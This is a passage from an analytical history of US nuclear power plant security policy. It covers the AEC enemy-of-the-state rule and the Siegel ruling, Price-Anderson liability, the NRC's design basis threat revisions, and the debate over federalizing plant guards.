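The AEC also appealed to the national defense principle, the tradition that the military deals with foreign enemies and all citizens share the burden. This is a good argument for paying for air defense out of taxes. But the AEC wrote in its notice that the risk of enemy attack "is shared by the nation as a whole". Although taxpayers everywhere share the cost of the Air Force, they don't share the risk equally, because a release of radiation from Turkey Point would mostly harm people in South Florida.

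The AEC said reactors were no different in this respect from other structures a modern economy depends on. The comparison is fair for a large dam, whose failure could drown people downstream, but weaker for a steel mill, because most of the damage from bombing a mill would be on site. Deinken cited a 1974 AEC draft study that estimated a severe reactor accident could kill 2,300 people, injure twice as many and destroy up to $6 billion of property. He thought successful sabotage could be as bad but was improbable, because saboteurs would have to get inside and disable several safety systems.

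The AEC's remaining reason was secrecy. Much of the information about enemy weapons and American defenses was classified, and the AEC thought it unwise to discuss even the public part in an open hearing. That explains why Siegel could not question witnesses about Cuban bombers in public, but not why owners should have no duty, because the AEC, which also produced the country's nuclear weapons, could have studied the danger in private and told applicants what to build.

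### What the court decided

A panel of three judges ruled against Siegel on August 6, 1968. To decide whether the AEC could leave enemy attack out of its licensing decisions, they first considered how much authority Congress had given it. President Eisenhower had warned in 1954 that it would be unwise to try to anticipate every problem of the new industry in law. Congress responded with a statute that the judges considered almost unique in how much it left to an agency. The section under which Florida Power & Light had applied directed the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation it needed to meet its obligations.

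The judges then agreed with the AEC about the two phrases in the statute. They concluded that Congress had used "common defense and security" to cover concerns such as the military's supply of nuclear material and the danger of that material reaching the wrong people, and that it had used public health and safety to mean protection from industrial accidents. They found no sign that Congress had wanted the AEC to consider enemy attack under either phrase.

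Siegel relied mainly on the Price-Anderson Act. The act excludes claims arising from an act of war, but a congressional committee had expected it to cover sabotage that could be shown not to be an act of war. Siegel took this as evidence that Congress had considered deliberate attacks on reactors. The judges called it "very slender support" and saw no reason why the scope of compensation should determine what the AEC had to examine before granting a license.

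The judges were also concerned that if Siegel won, every applicant would have to show that its plant was protected against all kinds of foreign attack for as long as it ran. The AEC had in effect decided that such a burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy, and the judges did not think that Congress had intended otherwise. Their opinion contains no estimate of what any protective measure would have cost and no discussion of a smaller duty, such as stopping a few saboteurs.

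According to the best-known passage, Congress expected an applicant to prove the plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity". He did not have to show that it could withstand whatever a foreign enemy might be able to use against it in 1984, 16 years after the decision.

Some attackers are hard to place in either category. A domestic bomber is neither the owner nor a foreign enemy. An employee who wrecks the controls for a foreign intelligence service is an enemy's saboteur, but the owner may have been negligent in hiring him. The judges did not have to decide such cases, because Siegel's main example was an air raid. A company worried about spies is more likely to face such an employee than an air raid.

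Siegel's procedural complaints failed too. A hearing did not have to cover a subject that the AEC could lawfully treat as irrelevant, and the chance to send written comments was enough for a general rule.

The D.C. Circuit held that the AEC was "well within the limits of the powers delegated to it by Congress", but not that the statute required the excuse. The AEC could therefore still withdraw the rule, and Congress could override it. The judges sympathized with the policy, but it was not their job to decide whether it was wise. Deinken grouped the decision with others in which courts deferred to the AEC, and suggested that judges found the science mysterious. Deferring to experts makes sense when the dispute is about how a reactor core melts. But whether a utility or the Air Force should prepare for Cuban bombers is mainly a question of who should carry a public burden, and reactor engineers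 have no special knowledge of that.

### An excuse without a payment

The rule saved Florida Power & Light money but, unlike a cleared contractor's contracts, provided no funding. If the company had put a bombproof roof on its reactors, it would have had to cover the cost itself or ask Florida's utility regulators to let it raise electricity prices. The regulators might well have asked why customers should pay for something the federal government considered unnecessary.

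Much of the saving probably went to electricity customers and the rest to shareholders, because regulated prices broadly follow a utility's costs. People near the plant depended on whatever general defense the government provided. In its notice, the AEC called the country's "defense and internal security capabilities" the basic safeguard against hostile acts. But the AEC did not command those forces, and its rule does not commit them to defend any plant.

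A fighter squadron that defends Miami also defends a reactor 25 miles away at almost no extra cost, so it would make little sense for the utility to buy its own fighters. The argument for relying on general defense is much weaker for sabotage. Fighter pilots cannot see two people cutting a fence, so somebody has to watch that fence, and an owner with no duty to watch it for foreign agents will do so only if another rule, or its own interest, gives it a reason.

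### Who bears the loss after an attack

If an attack released radiation, the Price-Anderson Act would determine how much of the public's loss the nuclear industry would have to cover. The limits below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Commercial reactor owners must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defenses. In return, the law limits their liability to the insurance available to the industry, which comes in two layers for reactors of at least 100 megawatts.

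Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, which cost an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, which brings the total from the private insurance and the 95 reactors to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay anything more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

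Suppose an attack causes $20 billion of damage to the public. The result depends on whether it was an act of war.

| Who pays | Sabotage that is not an act of war | Act of war |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's liability insurer | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| All owners of large reactors | Up to $15.8 billion | Nothing |
| The victims, unless Congress helps | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists theft and sabotage among the causes that the insurance covers. The law excludes claims arising from an act of war, and victims could not claim on their own insurance either, because property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. They might sue the reactor's owner for negligence, but the owner would presumably reply that federal regulations had excused it from defending against the attacker.

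The enemy rule and the war exclusion therefore have different boundaries. A foreign agent who secretly wrecks a reactor in peacetime is probably an enemy under 50.13, so the owner did not need specific measures against him. His sabotage may still fall short of an act of war, in which case the insurance would pay. In an air raid, the owner would have no duty to defend the reactor and the insurance would not pay for the damage. According to the committee report that Siegel cited, sabotage was covered if someone could show that it was not an act of war, which suggests that victims might have to prove this. They could find that difficult if the government could not establish who was responsible, or kept its evidence secret. According to testimony to the U.S. Senate in January 2002, the exclusion for acts of war also left it unclear whether the act covered terrorist attacks.

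The insurance also affects how much an owner gains from preventing an attack. In the $20 billion case, the owner of a single reactor would pay at most $165.9 million toward the public's losses, which is less than 1 percent of the total and no more than the owner of an undamaged reactor would pay. The law limits each reactor's share to $24.7 million a year, so the payments could be spread over about seven years. The prospect of losing its plant gives the owner a much stronger reason to prevent an attack. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance per site to stabilize and clean up the plant after an accident.

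Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because it spares owners the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay more slowly or not at all. US accidents provide little evidence for either side, because none has exhausted the first layer of insurance. The one that produced the most claims, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion.

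Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the shared insurance layer, and current NRC rules require them to carry at most $74 million of insurance. If the damage exceeds an owner's insurance, the federal government pays the rest, up to a combined total of $560 million. Six of NuScale Power's 77-megawatt reactors could share a single $74 million policy, leaving the government responsible for as much as $486 million.

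The act gives more protection to the private operators of the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. Their liability is limited to $16.6 billion per accident, and the department can cover all of it, so taxpayers would pay for the damages as well as the guards.

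## How the regulator chose which attacks reactor owners must stop, 1970s to 2006

The enemy-of-the-state rule excused reactor owners from preparing for foreign enemies, and in the late 1970s the NRC described the attackers they did have to stop in its first design basis threat (DBT). Owners may have to limit the damage from a stronger attack, called a beyond-DBT attack, for instance by planning how to fight a large fire, but they do not have to hire enough guards to defeat it. When the NRC adds a weapon to the DBT, owners must buy the extra protection. Defense against any weapon it leaves out falls to the police and the armed forces, or to nobody.

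### From a secret list to a guarded plant

The DBT for power reactors concerns radiological sabotage, meaning deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation. It specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and whether an employee helps them. The published regulations describe the attackers only in general terms, as several well-trained and dedicated people with weapons they can carry, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes a paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives.

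The NRC withholds the exact number of attackers, the list of weapons and the size of the bomb, because terrorists could use these details to plan an attack. People who live near a plant therefore cannot check whether the requirements are adequate.

Before an owner may run a plant, the NRC must approve its security plan. The plan describes the site's buildings and barriers and sets a minimum number of guards for the vital area, which contains the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. It also explains how the guards would respond to each kind of attack in the DBT. The owner then hires the guards, directly or through a contractor, and buys the fences, cameras and weapons.

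A good plan gets the guards to their posts before the attackers reach the equipment. Cameras and alarms alert the guards early, and fences and locked doors slow the attackers down. If the guards need two minutes to reach their bullet-resistant positions and the barriers delay the attackers for only one, the plan fails, however many guards there are.

NRC inspectors check every year that each plant is following its plan. Since late 2004 the NRC has also aimed to hold a force-on-force inspection at each site every three years, instead of every eight. A professional team typically stages three mock attacks over three days, using laser equipment in place of live weapons. The team tries to reach a target set, the smallest group of equipment that attackers would have to wreck to release radiation. It may use only the numbers, weapons and explosives in the DBT, so passing doesn't show whether a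 plant could stop a beyond-DBT attack.

### The first version and the truck bomb

Terrorists had never attacked an American power reactor, so the NRC based the first DBT on attacks against other targets. The official number of attackers in that DBT is secret, but the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit that has long criticized nuclear security, says it was three. Reactor owners paid for the guards and fences.

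In the mid-1970s the NRC had proposed that owners also install barriers against vehicles, but it dropped the idea and kept rejecting it for more than fifteen years. The NRC's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994) gives the history. In 1986 the agency accepted that a chain-link fence would not stop a vehicle, but it expected armed guards to respond quickly enough. In 1988 it decided against permanent protection from truck bombs and asked only for contingency plans. It denied a petition on the subject in 1991, partly because the United States had seen just one truck bombing, in 1970.

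Two incidents in February 1993 changed the NRC's mind. A driver forced a vehicle into the protected area of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and less than three weeks later terrorists exploded a van bomb with the force of 500 to 1,500 pounds of TNT at the World Trade Center in New York. NRC staff found no sign that anyone was planning to use a vehicle against a reactor. But the bombers had organized their attack inside the country with materials from the open market, and the staff concluded that a similar threat to a reactor could develop without warning.

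The 1994 rule added a four-wheel-drive vehicle to the DBT, which attackers might use to reach the plant quickly or as a bomb. Owners had until the end of February 1996 to install barriers. The NRC estimated that most sites would pay between $290,000 and just under $3 million, and that those needing barriers beyond their existing perimeter might pay up to $3.7 million. Even if all of the roughly 67 sites had paid the highest figure, the total would have been about $245 million. The NRC expected to spend about two staff-years on the rule, plus $40,000 for technical help from the Army Corps of Engineers.

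The NRC may impose a new requirement on existing plants regardless of cost if the public would not be adequately protected without it. Otherwise it must show that the requirement would make plants substantially safer and that the gain justifies the expense. The agency conceded that neither incident had changed what counted as adequate protection, so the barriers had to pass the cost test.

Industry groups objected that the NRC had not estimated how likely an attack was. The agency replied that nobody could put a credible number on it. Instead it calculated what would happen if somebody got a bomb to the worst spot inside a plant's perimeter, and found that the risk of damage to the reactor core could be high. Even without a probability for an attack, knowing the cost of a disaster is enough to work out how likely an attack must be to justify a barrier. A $3 million barrier certain to prevent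 a disaster costing $6 billion, the figure in the AEC's 1974 draft study, would be worth buying if the chance of an attack over the barrier's lifetime were more than 1 in 2,000.

The cost test also allowed some exceptions. Every site had to install barriers, but an owner could propose a cheaper defense against bombs if full protection would cost more than it was worth. This saved the owner money but left people nearby with slightly more risk.

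Utilities also invoked the enemy-of-the-state rule, arguing that anyone who attacked a reactor with a truck bomb would be an enemy of the United States. In its reply, the NRC treated the method of attack as more important than the attacker's nationality. It said that defending against a truck was very different from defending against a missile from Cuba, and that an American with no foreign help could obtain the vehicle, explosives and knowledge. It also said that making the federal government responsible for plant security because of truck bombs would be a "radical change".

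### The orders of April 2003

After September 11, 2001, the NRC sent its licensees a series of warnings. In February 2002 it ordered them to strengthen security, and in January 2003 it ordered them to tighten control over who could enter their plants. NRC's *All Operating Power Reactor Licensees; Order Modifying Licenses* (2003), issued on April 29, changed the license of every operating reactor with immediate effect. Owners had a year to submit new security plans and until October 29, 2004, to carry them out. They could ask for a hearing, but a request did not suspend the order.

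The revised DBT had more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Two companion orders limited guards' working hours and required more training. The 2003 order contains no estimate of what any of this would cost. The NRC justified the order as necessary to keep the public adequately protected, so the order did not have to pass the test applied to vehicle barriers nine years earlier.

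In its announcement, the NRC (2003) called the new DBT "the largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face "under existing law". This standard depends as much on what private guards can be expected to handle as on what terrorists could do, so a DBT that meets it may fall well short of the real threat. The commissioners acknowledged this, saying that defense against some threats, such as attacks from the air, was mainly the federal government's responsibility. But they did not use the enemy-of-the-state rule to excuse owners from defending against al Qaeda.

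Nuclear Engineering International reported that Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) called the order a positive step. By then the NRC had removed several of the things the industry had found hardest to accept.

### How the draft got shorter

To trace those removals, GAO's auditors compared drafts of the DBT with the staff's intelligence reports and the commissioners' written votes. They also interviewed NRC staff, three of the four commissioners who had voted in 2003, and officials from other agencies. They visited four plants, one in each NRC region, and observed three force-on-force inspections at two sites. They did not test the four plants' defenses, and four plants are too few to represent all 65 sites. The study is therefore better evidence of how the NRC made its decisions than of how secure the plants were.

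NRC staff began with worldwide intelligence on terrorist attacks. They asked, for example, whether terrorists had used a weapon only in countries at war, how easily they could buy it, and whether they had used it against a target as well guarded as a reactor. They also screened out anything that a foreign military was more likely to use than a terrorist group. In January 2003 they sent a draft to federal agencies, state governments and the industry. The NRC later wrote that it had specifically asked for comments on the "public-private threshold", the point at which a threat becomes too great for an owner's guards.

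NEI objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to an insider who would use violence. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Defending against the violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for staff, or $325 million a year for staff across the industry. These estimates came from the companies that would have to pay, which had a reason to estimate high. NEI also argued that the weapons and the bomb were typical of an enemy of the United States.

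| Part of the DBT | What NEI wanted | What the staff recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | No objection among its main points | An increase, based on the size of known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | A smaller bomb than in the draft | The size NEI had proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Several removed | Some of those removed | Two more removed |
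| Violent insider | Removed | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening employees |
| Weight each attacker carries | No objection among its main points | A limit based on how fast attackers must move | A lower limit |

The staff said terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, or the weapons the staff had dropped. But GAO noted that the intelligence had not changed when the staff made these revisions. The evidence for the two weapons the commissioners removed was strong. One had turned up in caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

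The memorandum recording the commissioners' decision did not explain the removal, and the commissioners took different positions in their individual votes. One considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that terrorists were increasingly likely to use them but wanted the staff to study whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to keep both and thought defending against one of them was affordable. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for private guards, but criticized them for having no agreed criteria for deciding this. They had not settled whether to consider cost or what made a weapon typical of an enemy.

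NRC officials denied that the industry's objections had caused the changes. They said the changes came from further analysis and from considering whether the defenses would be reasonable. They said the agency had deliberately analyzed intelligence and collected comments at the same time because the danger was urgent, and had since gone back to doing them one after the other. They also said the written votes explained the decisions well enough, and that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion.

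GAO did not prove that the industry had dictated the result, and the staff had kept the violent insider and one weapon over NEI's objections. Still, the process mixed up what terrorists could do with what owners should have to pay for. If the staff had first finished an account of the threat, and the commissioners had then publicly recorded which parts of it owners did not have to stop, the government would have had a list of the dangers left for it to handle. GAO recommended that a different NRC office deal with the industry and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. It later marked both as implemented, the second based on a 2007 rule.

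### A stricter standard where the government pays

The Department of Energy has its own DBT for the nuclear sites it owns. The department used much the same intelligence as the NRC, but its DBT for radiological sabotage included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not. Adding those weapons to the NRC's list would have required power plants to take substantial further measures.

The department's standard for sites that store nuclear weapons is stricter still. NRC officials considered it unfair to compare these sites with reactors, because a stolen weapon could do far more harm than sabotage at a power plant and because thieves have to get out while suicidal saboteurs do not. Those are good reasons to guard bombs more heavily than reactors, but they do not explain why the two agencies expected saboteurs to carry different weapons.

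Who pays may be part of the explanation. The Department of Energy can raise its standard if Congress provides the money, but the NRC has no money to offer owners, so the companies that have to pay for any increase will oppose it.

In a letter to NRC chairman Nils Diaz about the planned revision of the DBT, POGO criticized the NRC's standard, writing that private guards at the government's nuclear weapons sites had to defend against a threat more than three times the NRC's. This is a strong argument that private guards could do more than the NRC required, although the stakes are highest at weapons sites. The legal limits on plant guards could also change. In 2005, Congress gave the NRC the power to let them carry more advanced weapons.

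According to POGO, the 2003 orders raised the number of attackers only from three to five. In a note added to its copy of Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman (2003), *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*, the advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap also cited press reports that the increase was small. POGO wanted at least 12 to 14 attackers, the size of a US special forces squad. It reported that the attorneys general of six states had asked for at least 19, the number of hijackers on September 11. None of these groups could cite the official figure.

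POGO also believed that the commissioners had voted against making plants defend against rocket-propelled grenades. It said these grenades cost less than $10 in parts of West Africa, and screens could detonate them before they hit a building. Its most serious point was that outside help would come too late. The security experts it consulted thought that a suicidal attack would be over in 3 to 10 minutes, whereas outside police would need 90 minutes to two hours to arrive, learn the situation and start fighting. If they are right and the NRC leaves a weapon out of the DBT because stopping it is the government's responsibility, perhaps nobody would stop it in time.

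### The bill and who paid it

NEI put the cost of security improvements since September 11, 2001, at over $1.2 billion for all 65 sites by early 2006, or about $18 million a site. That includes the cost of complying with the earlier orders as well as the new DBT. GAO reported the industry's figure without checking it, but its auditors saw that plants had added a second ring of vehicle barriers, some made of boulders weighing up to 7 tons, along with cameras, bullet-resistant towers and more guards.

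Some owners spent money on security that the NRC did not require. Three of the four plants that GAO visited had more guards on each shift than the NRC's minimum, and one had installed an extra alarm system far outside its main fence. Exceeding the requirements helps protect a plant and also makes it easier to pass the next inspection.

Failing an inspection can be expensive. At one site that GAO observed, attackers got into the protected area in all three mock attacks and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The NRC required the site to add equipment before the inspectors left and scheduled another inspection. The owner said it spent $37 million over the next six months, about twice the industry average for the whole period since 2001. It raised its guard towers, demolished several buildings that attackers could hide behind and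 moved part of its vehicle barrier farther out. The NRC concluded at the second inspection that the plant had defended itself adequately.

Barriers are mostly a one-time expense, but guards must be paid every year. The plants together employed more than 5,000 guards, an average of about 75 per site across all shifts, according to industry figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

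No federal program reimbursed owners for these costs, so whether they could recover them depended on how they sold their electricity. In states that regulate rates, such as Georgia, a utility can ask the state commission to include reasonable security costs in what customers pay. It recovers guards' wages as operating expenses and the price of a barrier through depreciation, plus a return on the money it invested. Its shareholders may have to bear the increase until the next rate decision. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation with several reactors, sets its own rates and can pass the cost on without asking a state.

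Owners in competitive power markets could not recover their costs this way. Entergy, for example, sold power from its Indian Point reactors north of New York City at market prices. Those prices are largely set by the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, often a gas plant. The NRC's orders raised costs at reactors but not at gas plants, so they did little to raise the price, and reactor owners earned less. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. If its owner spreads $18 million over ten years, the cost is about 23 cents per megawatt-hour. A regulated utility could add that to its customers' bills, while a competitive owner would lose about $1.8 million a year in profit. Spending another $5 million a year on guards, NEI's estimate for defending against a violent insider, would reduce that owner's profit by nearly three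 times as much.

GAO did not examine how much of the $1.2 billion owners recovered. Under this arrangement, different people could pay for complying with the same NRC order at two identical reactors.

Since 1990, federal law has also required the NRC to collect most of its budget from reactor owners and its other licensees, about 90 percent by 2005. It charges them by the hour for inspections and license reviews, and recovers most of its other costs through annual fees. A force-on-force inspection takes 350 hours on site, so at an illustrative $200 an hour the owner would pay about $70,000 for inspectors to watch the mock attacks. In 2005 Congress left owners paying for security inspections but moved most of the NRC's other homeland security costs from licensees to taxpayers, starting in fiscal year 2007.

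## Who should guard the plants and where the owner's duty ends, 2001 to 2009

After September 11, 2001, several members of Congress wanted federal officers to replace the private guards whom reactor owners hired and paid. The NRC opposed the change and kept both the duty and the cost with the owners. It then had to explain how large an attack a private company's guards should be able to stop, which it did in a 2007 rule that a federal appeals court upheld in 2009.

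### The 1976 study of a federal force

The proposal for a federal guard force was much older than the 2001 attacks. The law that created the NRC in 1974 told it to assess whether it needed its own security agency. *Issues Related to Choosing a Guard Force Structure* (Higinbotham, Weinstock and colleagues, 1975) set out the questions that should determine the choice between private and federal guards. In the *Security Agency Study* (1976), the NRC's staff advised Congress against a federal force.

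The staff compared a hypothetical federal force with private guards as they might be under stricter training and qualification rules. They found no significant difference on 13 of 16 criteria, which included fitness, alertness and weapons. The other three were compliance with requirements, fit with the plant's normal operations, and control during a crisis. The staff's arguments tended to favor private guards, but the staff judged that neither force had a clear overall advantage.

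The NRC was comparing two guard forces that did not exist, so it had to rely on judgment, and it would have had to run one of them. It had about 2,250 employees. It expected the industry to grow within about ten years to about 150 reactors and 10 fuel facilities, which would have needed around 6,000 guards and perhaps 1,000 support staff.

The NRC staff also concluded that the agency could not use its employees as plant guards unless Congress passed a new law, because it could arm them only for their official duties. Federal police had traditionally dealt with federal crimes, including crimes against federal property, and the staff thought that using them to guard private plants would intrude on the states' role.

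The staff did not estimate what a federal force would cost. They reasoned that guards of a given quality cost about the same whoever employs them, because they need the same training and equipment. If so, replacing private guards with federal ones mostly changes who pays. The staff listed whether the cost would be shared fairly as an issue, but based their conclusion on how well the guards would perform.

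They also described two problems with private guards that came up again after 2001. The first was that private guards could not lawfully use automatic weapons such as the M-16 rifle without new federal legislation, and the NRC could not order owners to break state gun laws. For shipments of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the staff accepted that the government should expand its own escort force if only federal guards could get the necessary weapons. The other was that nobody could guarantee police would reach a plant within minutes, so the guards on site had to be able to hold out until reinforcements came.

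### The demands after September 11

In late November 2001 Senators Harry Reid, Hillary Clinton, Joseph Lieberman and James Jeffords introduced a bill to create a federal nuclear security force. Plant operators and general appropriations would have paid for it, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear agency opposes federalizing security workers* (2001). More than 5,000 private guards would have moved to the NRC's payroll. The bill would also have replaced the NRC's DBT with one written into law.

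The advocacy group Public Citizen supported the bill and accused the NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute of working as allies. Instead of the bill, both organizations wanted Congress to give private guards more authority and protection from lawsuits. Wenonah Hauter, who directed Public Citizen's energy program, complained that officials were "wringing their hands over rent-a-cop liability". But liability was a real concern. The staff of the 1976 study had thought that a private guard might hesitate to shoot for fear of a lawsuit over a mistake, whereas a federal guard was more likely to be immune. The NRC's chairman, Meserve, did ask Congress for a law on guards' firearms, but that request also followed from the 1976 study, so it is weak evidence of the industry's influence.

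Richard Meserve told a Senate committee in June 2002 that there was "no need, unlike the situation of airports, to federalize security". He said that nuclear security had not failed in any way that would justify a federal force, according to Government Executive's *NRC holds firm on keeping nuclear security forces private* (2002). That year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also told Congress that power plants had been among the country's best defended infrastructure for decades. Terrorists had never attacked an American power reactor, so this record could not show how the guards would perform against them.

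The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its fullest reasons in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied its new rule. It had no authority to put federal guards in the plants or to order the armed forces to defend them. That is a good reason for not doing so by regulation, but it does not address the argument that Congress should change the law.

The NRC's main practical objection to federal guards was that they would divide command inside the plant. An expert quoted in Government Executive's *Expert speaks out against federalizing nuclear security workforce* (2002) had warned of "dual power structures". During an attack, guards may want to lock a door that the reactor's operators need to use to reach a pump. One manager can decide if both groups work for the owner, but if the guards answer to a federal agency, the two groups may lose time arguing over who is in charge. The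 NRC did not have this objection to National Guard troops and police outside the plant, whom it could add quickly when the danger rose.

A federal guard force would also have turned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from a regulator that inspects guards into an agency that employs them. The NRC thought the country should divide security spending among all kinds of sensitive sites according to their risks, which would be harder if nuclear plants had a separate federal force.

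The agency estimated that a federal force could cost the government more than $1 billion a year. It expected to need more than 7,000 new employees, over twice its existing staff, because it assumed that the force would have to prepare for a greater threat. It called the increase in the federal budget needless, but much of the money would only have replaced what owners were already spending. If a federal guard costs the same as a private one, only about $290 million of each $1 billion would have been new spending for the country, because about 5,000 of the 7,000 employees would have replaced guards on the owners' payrolls.

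Congress did not pass the bill.

### Airport screeners and Britain's nuclear police

Who employs the guards and who pays them are separate choices, and governments have combined them in different ways.

| Site | Who employs the guards or screeners | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | The owner or its contractor | The owner, and its customers where it can raise prices |
| US nuclear weapons sites | Private contractors | Taxpayers |
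| US airports | Mostly the federal government | Passengers and taxpayers, and until 2014 airlines |
| British nuclear sites | A public police force | Mostly the site operators |

Before September 11, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. In November 2001, Congress made screening a federal job and gave it to a new agency, the Transportation Security Administration. Passengers were charged $2.50 for each flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip, and airlines were charged up to what they had spent on screening in 2000. The airlines therefore kept paying about as much as before, while passengers and taxpayers paid for the increase.

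Congress could have divided the cost of guarding reactors in the same way, with owners paying as much as they had before the attacks. American reactors generated about 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year at the time, so raising $1 billion would have taken a fee of an eighth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Every airline's passengers pay the airport fee, but a fee on nuclear power alone would have reduced the profits of owners who sold at market prices, as the NRC's orders did. Only a fee on all electricity would have avoided this.

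Federal employment does not guarantee good results. In 2014 the NRC found one failure to protect a set of vital equipment in 23 mock attacks on reactors and fuel facilities, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents*. In 2015, press reports said that federal airport screeners had missed mock explosives or banned weapons in 95 percent of tests. The magazine noted that the test methods differ. A screener must find one hidden object among thousands of passengers, while plant guards know in advance that a mock attack is coming, so we cannot tell from these results which kind of employer is better.

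Britain instead set up the Civil Nuclear Constabulary in April 2005, an armed police force that replaced the UK Atomic Energy Authority's constabulary. The force has more than 1,500 officers and support staff and a budget of about £100 million a year. Its officers guard nuclear sites and escort nuclear material in transit, and they typically have police powers within 5 kilometers of a site. The government's police authority oversees the force and charges most of its cost to the site operators. The nuclear industry recommends five of the authority's eight members, so the companies that pay have a say in how the force is run. Taxpayers still bear a good part of the cost, because a public body owns Sellafield, the largest site.

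Under this system, owners can pay for guards with police powers and weapons that private guards could not lawfully carry. The NRC's fear of divided command applies to Britain too, since the officers answer to a chief constable, not the plant's manager. British plants have operated this way for years, which suggests that managers and police can work out who is in charge, though no foreign attack has tested the arrangement.

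### The largest attack a private force can stop

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise the design basis threat through a formal rule (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The act listed 12 factors for the agency to consider, including the events of September 11, attacks by several large teams, and threats from the air and water. The NRC received 919 comments on its draft and issued the final rule in March 2007.

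The published text describes attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many, and may have help from more than one insider. The rule added cyber attacks and bombs carried by boat. It also changed the description of the attackers' weapons from "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons to "including" them, which lets the NRC add heavier ones later.

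The rule added little to owners' costs at first, because the NRC had already imposed similar requirements through orders. But the secret details of the DBT are in guidance documents, which the agency can change without changing the rule. Advocacy groups complained that this amounted to secret rulemaking. Industry groups also objected, because the NRC could raise costs without giving them a formal chance to comment. The agency replied that the guidance was not legally binding and that it would document its reasons for any changes.

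The limit on the owner's duty depends on what guards can do. The DBT covers attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend", whatever their nationality or sponsor. The enemy-of-the-state rule uses a different test, so an attack may fall under one rule, both or neither.

| Attack | Within the DBT? | By an enemy of the United States? | What the owner must do |
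|---|---|---|---|
| A few Americans with rifles and explosives | Yes | No | Be able to defeat them |
| The same number of foreign agents with the same weapons | Yes | Yes | Be able to defeat them |
| American terrorists in a hijacked airliner | No | No | Limit the damage |
| A foreign missile | No | Yes | Nothing specifically against missiles |

In the second case, the enemy rule does not excuse the owner, because it exempts owners only from measures aimed specifically at an enemy. The NRC said it had written the 1967 rule mainly for attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out. That reading is narrower than the one from 1974, when an AEC appeal board excused owners from designing plants against malicious attackers of any kind.

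Industry groups argued that any increase in the DBT would conflict with the enemy rule. The NRC disagreed, writing that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are not equivalent concepts and that it could add to the DBT if the threat changed or private guards gained better means of defense. Defending against a state attacker can therefore become the owner's responsibility without a change to the enemy rule. For example, if guards could stop armed drones, the NRC could require owners to defend against them, even if foreign governments were the most likely users.

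### No fixed line between owner and government

Owners had wanted a clear boundary since 2001. They particularly wanted to know where their own responsibility ended and an act of war began, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Democrats will propose federalizing nuclear plant guards*. Several commenters on the 2007 rule also asked the NRC to define where the owner's job stopped and the government's started. Some argued that the government had to take over a plant's security if a private force could not reasonably stop an attack.

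The NRC answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It expected guards to fight any attacker, however strong, and to become gradually less effective as the attack grew beyond what they had trained for. It also expected owners, police and federal agencies to use whatever they had, whether or not the attack exceeded that level. A plan with a sharp boundary might discourage them from helping one another when an attack was close to it.

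This is realistic about how a fight would go, but it does not settle who buys the equipment and trains the people for a beyond-DBT attack before it happens. For such an attack, the owner's only duty is to limit the damage. Without a boundary, the police and the federal agencies can each assume that another will prepare for the rest.

Like POGO, two commenters warned that outside help would arrive too late, especially in large metropolitan areas. The NRC replied that the abilities of outside responders were beyond the scope of the rule. It pointed to reviews led by the Department of Homeland Security, in which federal agencies, owners and local police studied each site together and looked for cheap improvements. These reviews could reveal gaps in a plant's defenses but did not make any agency responsible for paying to close them.

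### Whether "reasonable" means affordable

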